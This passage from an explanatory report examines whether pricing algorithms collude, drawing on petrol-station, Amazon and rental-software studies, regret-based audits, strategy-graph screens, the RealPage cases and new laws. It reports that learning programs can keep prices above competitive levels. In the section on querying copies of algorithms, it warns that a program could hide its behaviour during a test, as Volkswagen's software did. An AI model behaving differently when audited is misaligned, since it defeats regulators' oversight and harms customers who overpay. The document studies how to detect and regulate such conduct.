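For each sign, the researchers tested every week as a possible break and chose the one where behaviour before and after differed most clearly. Because a single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two signs had breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017. Software companies' promotional material suggests that such tools became widely available in Germany at that time.

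A January 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, which used a slightly different set of signs, shows how large the breaks were. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine. Those with a break in response time took 54 minutes to react to a rival, down from 64.

Other developments could have caused changes of this size. German stations changed prices once or twice a day when the reporting system began and now change them up to about 20 times a day, according to *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024), a report for the Swedish Competition Authority. A station only following this trend could look like an adopter. There is also some doubt about who was selling the software. A trade magazine reported that the Danish company a2i Systems had offered its product in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers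 that it had never been active there.

### Why adoption isn't random

Even a perfect list of adopters wouldn't show how the software affected margins. Stations that adopted it were in denser areas and faced more competitors, and they may have had better managers. Any of these differences could have changed their margins.

Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using decisions made at each brand's headquarters. A brand can train its stations' staff and help pay for new equipment, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own neighbourhood. The researchers couldn't observe these decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's other stations that seemed to have adopted as a proxy. In the draft, a station was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to adopt when this share was 10 points higher.

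Suppose that adoption of the software rises by 20 percentage points more at one brand's stations than at another's, and the first brand's average margin rises by 0.2 cents more. If the software caused the whole difference in margins, it raised the margin by 1 cent at each station that adopted it, because 0.2 divided by 20% is 1.

Economists call this method instrumental variables. In the draft, a comparison without it showed a negligible effect on margins. Assad and colleagues attribute that to differences between stations that adopt and those that don't. This explanation is plausible, but it means the finding is only as reliable as the method.

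The researchers assume that a brand's decision affects margins only through the software. If a brand changed its whole pricing policy at the same time, its stations could show both breaks and higher margins. As a check, the researchers used local availability of fast internet in place of the brand's decisions and found similar, somewhat larger effects for individual stations. They couldn't repeat this check for pairs of neighbouring stations because their internet data covered areas too large to tell neighbours apart.

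The test may also miss some stations that adopted. If it detected only half of them in the example above, adoption really rose by 40 points and the true effect was 0.5 cents. Assad and colleagues expected missed adopters to make their estimates too low, but with this method the estimates can end up too high.

### Margins with and without rivals

A station's margin here is its price minus taxes and the wholesale price of petrol, and averaged about 8 cents per litre. In the published study, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on local competition:

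- Stations with no local rival showed no increase.
- Margins also didn't rise in markets with two or three stations if only some of them adopted.
- When every station in such a market adopted, margins rose by 3.1 cents per litre, or 36%, according to Friberg (2024), in *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a Swedish review of the research.

With German sales tax, an extra 3.1 cents adds about €1.85 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. The published estimates are higher than those in Assad's 2020 working paper, an early version of the study that economists still sometimes cite:

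| Version | Average increase in margin after adoption | Increase when all stations in a small market adopted | Size of those markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% | Two stations |
| January 2021 draft | 9% | 38% | Two stations |
| Published article, 2024 | 15% | 36% | Two or three stations |

The researchers made several changes between versions, including to the type of petrol studied, the signs used to identify adoption and the definition of a local market. The draft treated each postcode as a market, while the published article grouped stations by driving time. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the pattern, which is the same in all three versions.

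Margins took time to rise. In the draft's two-station markets, they were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. The published article also found the full effect only after more than a year.

These estimates come from a small part of the data. Only about 100 of the draft's nearly 1,300 two-station markets had two adopters by the end of 2018. The draft's estimate for those markets was an increase of 3.2 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The figure for more than a year after adoption is even less certain, because it could include only markets where both stations had adopted by the end of 2017.

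### Why the pattern points to interaction

Better demand estimates don't easily explain why pricing software would raise margins only once every station in the market had adopted it. They could raise a station's margins, for example by letting it charge more at busy times, whether or not its rival had the same software.

The comparison with stations that had no local rival supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In the draft, adoption raised margins by 0.3 cents at these stations and by 0.9 cents at the others, but the first estimate is uncertain enough that the two effects could be equal.

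Stations also began to respond to each other differently. In the draft's two-station markets, once both had adopted, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to follow a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Before adoption, the station that usually charged more undercut its neighbour on about 10% of days, which practically stopped after both adopted.

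Undercutting is much less attractive when rivals respond quickly. If a station cuts its price by 2 cents and its rival matches the cut five minutes later, the first station attracts extra drivers for only those five minutes but earns 2 cents less on every litre until prices recover. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable.

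We would expect to see this under enforced collusion, but it doesn't establish collusion, because stations also follow price cuts under ordinary competition. The researchers also had no sales figures, so they couldn't calculate whether a cut lost money. Nobody can force a price cut at a real town's petrol stations, as Tran and Yu could in a copy of their simulated market.

It is also unclear whether the software learned anything. Friberg points out that many German programs may have followed fixed rules. A rule to match the nearest rival within five minutes would discourage price cuts as effectively as a learned strategy. The software companies advertise machine learning, but most reveal few details. One of them, a2i, has published more than most, but its description doesn't mention the deliberate exploration that Q-learning sellers rely on.

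The slow rise in margins is the best evidence for learning, because a fixed matching rule would have raised them from the first day. Assad and colleagues also argue that if the programs had simply failed to learn to compete, margins would have started high and then fallen. But prices can drift upwards without any threat of retaliation, as they did in Baek and colleagues' model, where sellers left their rivals out of their demand estimates. Station owners could also have adjusted the software's settings over the year.

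The timing doesn't match the Q-learning simulations closely either. At nine price changes a day, a station makes about 3,300 in a year, while the simulated sellers needed more than a million periods. If the German software learned to avoid price cuts, it probably used a faster method or data from many stations.

Shared software could also explain why margins rose only when every station adopted pricing software. If two neighbouring stations bought from the same company, its program might use data from both to set their prices. The same concern has led to US court cases over rent-setting software. Assad and colleagues couldn't see which program a station used, and Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company in the study.

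### Swedish stations with known dates

Friberg had the information that was missing in Germany. Sweden's four largest petrol chains had to give a government inquiry data on their prices and pricing tools from January 2021 to August 2023. One chain had used AI pricing at eight stations, and Friberg knew the exact dates each station had started and stopped using it.

The AI changed pricing at these stations by far more than the typical break in the German data. The stations went from 33 price changes a month to 286, and their median price rise shrank from 0.29 kronor to 0.01.

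Margins fell slightly. Stations using AI earned 0.11 kronor (about 1 euro cent) less per litre than other stations in the same chain. The difference was 0.14 kronor when Friberg compared only the four stations that started in December 2022 with others in the same region. This may overstate the loss, because the calculation doesn't give more weight to hours with more sales. Friberg (2025) reports in an English version of the study, *Pricing Algorithms*, that the AI stations charged relatively more in the afternoon, when demand peaks.

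These results are consistent with the German ones. Only one chain used AI, so its rivals set prices by hand or with simpler programs, and in Germany margins didn't rise when only some stations adopted AI. The data also cover less than nine months of AI use at four of the eight stations. The study is good evidence that AI pricing doesn't automatically raise margins, but it doesn't show what happens when AI programs compete with each other for a long time.

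Friberg also studied programs that follow fixed rules, which three of the four chains used. In areas with only two stations, these programs responded to price cuts faster than people did. Two of the chains bought their programs from the same company, but Friberg found little difference between markets where rivals had the same supplier and markets where they had different ones. This is weak evidence that shared software doesn't cause high prices, because this part of the study was mainly descriptive.

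Access to rivals' prices can also affect margins, however clever the software is. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies petrol companies that shared detailed, frequent price data until a settlement in a competition case cut one of them off. Competition then weakened and margins rose, even though that company could no longer see price cuts as easily, which might be expected to make collusion harder. Byrne and colleagues explain that a company that can't follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its own price. As with the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's model, such a commitment can raise prices without any punishment.

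### Price cuts and resets on Amazon

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studied repricing tools, which change a seller's price automatically, on Amazon's marketplace. At first, the tools made these markets more competitive. Sellers that started using one cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

The companies that make these tools responded with "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an item, and each has a program that undercuts the other by a cent. Their prices will fall until almost no profit is left. If one program raises its price back to $20 every night, the other will follow it up to $19.99, and the undercutting will start again from a much higher price.

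Musolff found that when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both its competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. An increase of that size would almost exactly reverse the earlier 10% fall, although the two estimates come from different comparisons and may not apply to the same products.

The resulting cycles look like those of Klein's Q-learning sellers, but here people designed the strategy. The resetting seller also doesn't punish anyone. It raises its price to encourage its competitors to follow, even though they will undercut it. This is clear evidence that simple programs can raise prices together in a real market, but not that they learned to do so.

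In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Such cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool. But the model suggests that they could become much more common, and prices much higher, if sellers keep using the tools now available.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) shows why the effect could differ between products. It combines Amazon data with simulations of learning programs that choose both a price and how much to spend on advertising. Programs that learn not to outbid each other for advertisements have lower costs, so they can charge lower prices. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices rise above the competitive level when shoppers compare many products, as they often do for electronics.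 Advertising matters more for products such as toothpaste, where shoppers tend to buy one of the first items they see.

The learning programs in this study are simulated, so the results show that coordination could benefit customers in some markets, not that it already does. The results also complicate the usual view that careful shoppers keep prices down. If sellers use such programs, coordination could cost shoppers the most money on the products they compare most.

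A shop that can change prices quickly doesn't necessarily charge more. TechSpot's *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing* describes research on a grocery chain that installed digital shelf labels in 2022. Temporary price rises affected 0.005% of products a day before the change, and that share rose by only 0.0006 percentage points afterwards. The chain also offered slightly more discounts. The study examined the labels, not pricing algorithms, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if competing shops let software set their prices.

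### Firms that hire for AI pricing

Petrol stations and Amazon sellers are a small part of the economy. In *The Rise of AI Pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at firms across many US industries. They couldn't observe the firms' software either, so they searched job advertisements for pricing jobs that required AI skills and linked these to the firms' accounts.

Larger and more productive firms were more likely to hire for such jobs. The Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that when the share of a firm's pricing jobs that involved AI was 1 percentage point higher, its sales grew by over 1% more during the whole period and its number of employees by nearly 3% more. Its markup, the ratio of price to cost, grew by 0.3% more. For example, a firm that had charged 1.300 times its cost would now charge about 1.304 times.

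A higher markup doesn't have to mean a higher price, because a firm's costs may have fallen. The growth in sales and employment also doesn't suggest a cartel, which would usually sell less. But firms that were already growing may have been more likely to hire AI specialists, so the figures don't show that AI pricing caused any of these changes.

In their 2024 working paper, Adams and colleagues show that a model of a single firm without competitors can explain the pattern. The firm doesn't know exactly how much customers will pay, so it invests in AI to find out. A large firm gains more from this knowledge because it can apply it to more sales. Markups can therefore rise with AI pricing even when there is nobody to collude with. This doesn't rule out collusion in particular markets, because figures for whole firms can't show how one seller responds when another cuts its price.

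## Detecting collusion from outside

Tran and Yu could copy a market and force one seller to cut its price, but a competition authority usually sees only prices and perhaps some sales figures.

### What prices alone leave open

An investigator has to know the competitive price to judge whether a price is too high, and the competitive price depends on costs and demand. In the two-seller logit market, a price of 1.70 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices if a unit costs 1. But 1.70 is the competitive price if a unit costs 1.26, or if a unit costs 1 and customers are less willing to switch, with μ at 0.42 instead of 0.25. Sellers know their own costs best and may have reason to overstate them.

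Prices that move together don't prove collusion either. Petrol stations all raise their prices when wholesale petrol becomes more expensive. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher on weekdays. Even without a common cause, a seller that cares only about current profit will usually respond to a rival's price cut with a smaller cut of its own.

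A successful threat of punishment leaves little trace, because nobody has to carry it out. But an absence of price wars isn't evidence of a threat, since the Q-learning sellers that Chica and colleagues studied could keep a high price by never trying to undercut each other. If two sellers always charge the same price, an observer never learns how they would respond to a different one.

Pricing software is also hard to identify and examine. Assad and colleagues had to infer from price patterns which German petrol stations used it. Even if an authority obtains a program, the firm may have updated it since the period under investigation, and a program that is still learning changes with every sale.

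### Screens of prices and bids

A screen searches market data for patterns that competition rarely produces, such as prices that stay the same while costs change. It needs only prices and a rough measure of costs, so an authority can check many markets and decide which to investigate.

Stable prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers would also keep their prices constant if costs and demand never changed. A screen for stability would miss Q-learning sellers whose high prices move in cycles, and it would wrongly flag a shop whose prices stay fixed because it reprints its catalogue once a year.

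Auctions allow a sharper test because their rules determine how bids turn into sales. Hartline, Long and Zhang describe a method that Chassang and co-authors published in 2022 for procurement auctions, in which firms bid for contracts. The method checks whether a firm would have earned more by changing all its bids by the same percentage.

Suppose the lowest bid wins, and a firm won 30 contracts at $100,000 each when the next-lowest bid was always at least 5% higher. If it had raised all its bids by 2%, it would have kept every contract and earned $60,000 more, whatever its costs were. A firm bidding competitively would eventually notice this. A cartel might produce this pattern if its other members bid high so that the chosen firm was sure to win.

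This test needs every firm's bids. It would miss a cartel whose losing members bid just above the winner, and it could flag an honest firm that had bid cautiously in a few auctions.

### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit for sellers that post prices. A seller passes if it responds about as well as it can to the market it faces. A cartel member should fail, because it keeps passing up profitable price cuts. The auditor doesn't need to know the demand formula or the rivals' strategies.

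The audit measures swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret:

Swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round. The rule σ replaces each price the seller charged with another, such as 0.60 with 0.50. As with ordinary regret, the calculation leaves out any later retaliation by rivals.

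In the example market, each customer values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1. The customer buys the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither is worth its price. Seller 1's cost is 0.10 and seller 2's is 0.20, so the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the sellers instead charge 0.60 and 0.65 in every round. The table shows what seller 1 would have earned at other prices if seller 2 still charged 0.65.

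| Seller 1's price | Share of customers it serves | Profit if its cost is 0.10 | Profit if its cost is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 43.9% | 0.1755 | 0.1097 |
| 0.55 | 38.9% | 0.1749 | 0.1166 |
| 0.60 (actual) | 33.9% | 0.1694 | 0.1186 |
| 0.65 | 28.9% | 0.1588 | 0.1155 |

Given its true cost of 0.10, seller 1 would have earned 0.0061 more per round, about 4% of its profit, by charging 0.50. A seller learning to compete would gradually eliminate this forgone profit, called regret, but a cartel member would not.

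The auditor can't see the sales that other prices would have produced, so it has to estimate them from the seller's own experiments. In each round, the seller's program picks its price partly at random and records the price, the sales and the probability of each price. If the program charges 0.50 in 5% of rounds, the auditor counts every sale in those rounds 20 times. On average, this gives the number of sales the seller would have made by charging 0.50 in every round.

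### Whom the audit misses and whom it wrongly fails

The last column of the table shows how a colluding seller can pass the audit. The auditor doesn't know the seller's cost, so it calculates the regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result. If 0.25 is a plausible cost, seller 1 passes, because 0.60 would be its best price at that cost.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports this problem in a simulation of the same market. Two Q-learning sellers without memory mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, seller 1 would fail the audit only if the auditor could rule out the higher cost. The paper recommends investigating which costs are reasonable in the industry, and suggests that outside software companies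 could log the costs their customers enter.

A seller with poor software can fail the test without colluding. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are widely available and a firm has no legitimate reason to use a bad one.

Sellers that rarely experiment with prices are harder to audit. The 2024 audit required the program to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. Hartline and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2025, but their newer audit assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried. If a seller with a cost of 0.10 had always charged 0.60, the auditor would assume that every customer might have bought at 0.55, for a profit of 0.45, so the seller would fail the audit even if 0.60 were the competitive price.

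The audit may also need an enormous amount of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices, none above 1, and uses each at least 1% of the time. For 95% confidence at a regret threshold of 0.01, the formula in the 2025 paper requires about 170 billion rounds. That figure is a worst-case guarantee, and the simulation used only a million rounds. Even so, the method suits busy online markets better than petrol stations.

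### Low regret at high prices

Ordinary regret would be too weak a test. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example in which seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price. Seller 1 earns 0.178 per round, while the best single price would have earned 0.177, so its ordinary regret is negative. But its swap regret is positive, because it would have earned 0.191 by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 and keeping the 0.30 price.

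A seller with no swap regret can still support high prices. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the learner does so when it faces an optimiser. An authority that audited only the learner would therefore find nothing wrong.

The optimiser would fail the test because the learner almost always charges just under 1, so by charging slightly less the optimiser could have won every customer and earned nearly 1 per round instead of 0.37. Hartline and colleagues therefore want every seller to pass. If they all do, their prices should approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing one of its prices with another. Bichler and colleagues show that in several standard pricing markets, prices in such equilibria are at or close to the competitive price.

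The audit can still miss high prices when one seller changes its prices faster than the other. Brown and MacKay's slow seller charges 1.50 because it expects the fast seller to react to any price cut. If an audit round lasts as long as the slow seller keeps its price fixed, the sales recorded at each price already include that reaction. Both sellers would then pass, although their prices are well above the competitive level.

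### Extensions in 2026

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes turning the audit's standard into law by requiring sellers to use algorithms whose swap regret shrinks to zero. A firm could comply whatever its rivals did. But the authority would still estimate each seller's cost by choosing the value that gives the lowest regret, so a colluding seller could pass if a cost above its true one seemed plausible. A seller whose algorithm optimised poorly would still fail, even if it wasn't colluding.

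In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) challenge rules that would stop algorithms from exchanging any useful information, even implicitly. They prove that in some games, learning algorithms that use their information well can't avoid creating more of it. They don't add a test for collusion.

In the proof sketch, a learner chooses among three actions. The actions earn 1/2, −1 and 0 in the first half of the rounds, and −1, 1 and 0 in the second half, so no single action earns more than zero overall. A learner with no swap regret takes the first action throughout the first half, because otherwise it would have regret by the halfway point. It must then switch to the second action before its losses from the first exceed its earlier gains. It earns at least 1/4 per round on average. It can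 beat every fixed action because its choices follow the state of its environment. If that environment is another learner, the first learner's choices contain useful information about its rival.

This is a good argument against banning all implicit communication. But Hartline and colleagues concede that their worst-case example may not be representative, and the example has little bearing on rules against pooling private data. They recommend closer scrutiny of shared software companies and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

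### Questioning a copy of the algorithm

An authority could demand access to the software, but reading the code reveals little if the pricing rule is inside a neural network. Harrington has proposed running algorithms on simulated inputs. Hartline and colleagues object that real inputs vary so much that such tests could cover only a small part of them. They also warn that a program could hide its behaviour during a test, as Volkswagen's software did in the emissions scandal.

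*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) suggests that a competition authority query frozen pricing policies for the prices they would set in every possible situation. The authority doesn't need the code, the price history or an estimate of demand. It draws each combination of last prices as a point, with an arrow to the combination the policies would set next.

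If two sellers compete regardless of what happened before, every arrow leads straight to the competitive prices. If they punish price cuts and then forgive, most arrows lead first to low prices and from there back to high ones, which makes the low-price point a bottleneck.

In a market with three possible prices, and therefore nine points, Eschenbaum and Meylahn examined all 101 equilibria. The largest bottleneck was always 1 in equilibria classed as competitive, and at least 5 out of a possible 8 in fully collusive ones. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices. Bottleneck size had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit index, which is strong enough to help choose cases to investigate but too weak to establish collusion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn write that the screen "is not a finding of collusion".

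The screen misses permanent punishments. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, 27 included a grim trigger that could protect a higher price. The screen would also flag sellers whose bottleneck came from an operational constraint or from arbitrary replies in situations that training had barely reached. And a bottleneck doesn't show that the punishment is strong enough to deter the best deviation. In nearly all the Q-learning pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined, the punishment was too weak to do so.

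The number of questions quickly becomes unmanageable in more complex markets. With 15 possible prices, two sellers with one period of memory can face 225 situations, but three sellers with two periods of memory can face more than 11 million. A frozen copy also omits whatever the algorithm learns later, and the authority has to verify that the firm uses the copy it supplied.

An authority could also let copies of the programs compete in a simulated market. This requires every seller's program and a realistic model of demand. A test against an unfamiliar rival could clear a program that colludes with its usual rival, since Q-learning sellers lost most of their high prices when paired with new rivals. A test that pairs a program with itself could flag an innocent seller, because UCB sellers often reach high prices against copies of themselves but compete against other algorithms. An agent's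 written reasoning is not enough to show either collusion or competition.

### Proving an agreement

Even convincing evidence of a punishment scheme may not prove that firms broke the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Hartline, Long and Zhang quote a 1993 Supreme Court decision that described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough. The evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

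The requirement has a practical basis. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote that courts could hardly devise a remedy for tacit collusion, because they would have to order a firm to ignore how its competitors were likely to react.

Some agreements, including price fixing and market division, are illegal per se, so a court doesn't have to decide whether they harmed competition. Courts judge many others under the rule of reason, weighing their purpose and effects. So what investigators need to prove depends on how the software came to set high prices.

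David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, agreed in 2015 to plead guilty to price fixing. He and other sellers had agreed to coordinate their prices, and he wrote code to carry out the agreement. Prosecutors didn't need to estimate a competitive price or show that the software had learned anything, because people had made the agreement.

The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, rests on less direct evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords agreed to share private data, such as renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, for use in each other's pricing. It also alleges that they agreed with RealPage to use software that both sides knew would align rents.

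The government cited RealPage's contracts, "guardrails" in the software that tended to push rents above the competitive level, and meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies. This kind of proof doesn't require one landlord to have promised another that it would charge a particular rent.

Rent data alone would be less persuasive evidence of collusion. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite research by Calder-Wang and Kim that links shared rental software to higher rents during economic recoveries. Coordination could explain this link, but so could software that responds faster to rising demand.

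If firms separately adopt programs that learn to keep prices high, there may be no contract, shared data or message as evidence of an agreement. Conjeaud and colleagues note that early work concluded that tacit collusion by autonomous algorithms doesn't violate the Sherman Act. Showing that such programs punish price cuts is not enough to prove an agreement.

### RealPage at the end of 2026

The federal government sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 with these main terms:

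- The software can't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, apart from narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject its recommendations.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that in May 2026 the government defended the RealPage settlement against criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement. A later U.S. Department of Justice filing refers to the court's final judgment on RealPage as already entered.

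Landlords have settled too. A judge approved the federal settlement with Greystar in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). In July the government proposed one with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. Under that settlement, Willow Bridge would be barred from using pricing software that relies on other landlords' private data, and would have to let the government inspect the code of its own software (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *Competitive Impact Statement*). Claims against other landlords were still open then.

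States have brought their own claims. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports that the District of Columbia settled with two landlords.

The largest payment will go to renters, who sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court hasn't decided who is right. The settlements restrict what these firms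 can do but don't establish whether using shared pricing software amounts to an illegal agreement.

### Rules on pricing algorithms

State and federal lawmakers have mostly focused on software that competitors share:

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Bans the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing others to adopt its prices | In force since January 2026 |
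| New York | Bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates prices using data from several owners | In force since December 2025 |
| US federal law | Prohibits agreements that restrain trade, with no special statute for pricing algorithms | In force |
| Proposed US federal law, Senate bill S.232 | Would ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' private data | Introduced in January 2025 and sent to committee |
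| European Union | Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices" | In force |

Hartline and colleagues still listed the Senate bill as a proposal in July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

A concerted practice in EU law is coordination that falls short of a full agreement. In the Eturas case of 2016, the operator of an online booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm can't avoid responsibility by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. But EU law allows firms to adapt independently to what they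 see competitors doing, so it too is hard to apply to separately trained programs.

### Intent, design or prices

When liability depends on agreement, firms know what to avoid and courts know what to look for. But this rule leaves customers unprotected if programs reach cartel-like prices on their own. It also gives firms a reason not to find out why their software is so profitable.

Harrington proposes banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, whatever their owners intended. Chassang and Ortner would have firms attach a monitoring program that keeps regret low. Conjeaud and colleagues favour limits on the data that algorithms can use, because collusion depended strongly on which data the algorithms had in their simulations of sellers that reprice at different times.

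Regulators can use design rules to intervene before customers overpay, but a learned punishment scheme may not appear anywhere in the code. Limits on data can also backfire, as they did in the petrol market that Byrne and colleagues studied.

Judging prices directly would fit the broad definition of collusion, which depends only on the outcome for customers. But an authority would have to estimate the competitive price, and it could punish a firm whose prices were high only because it reprices slowly or has loyal customers.

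The regret audit is a compromise, because it judges how each seller behaved without setting a maximum price. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a firm that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive or a competitive program. If the firm ends up running the competitive one, it passes the audit, although a rule based on intent might condemn it. They prove that no test based only on the firm's data could detect the program that didn't run.

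The audit would also shift the burden of proof from authorities, who now have to prove an agreement, to sellers, who would have to collect enough data to show that they compete. This is more reasonable for a large online retailer that already experiments with prices than for a small shop. Because costs are uncertain and a seller can fail for many innocent reasons, a failed audit is better grounds for an investigation than for a penalty.
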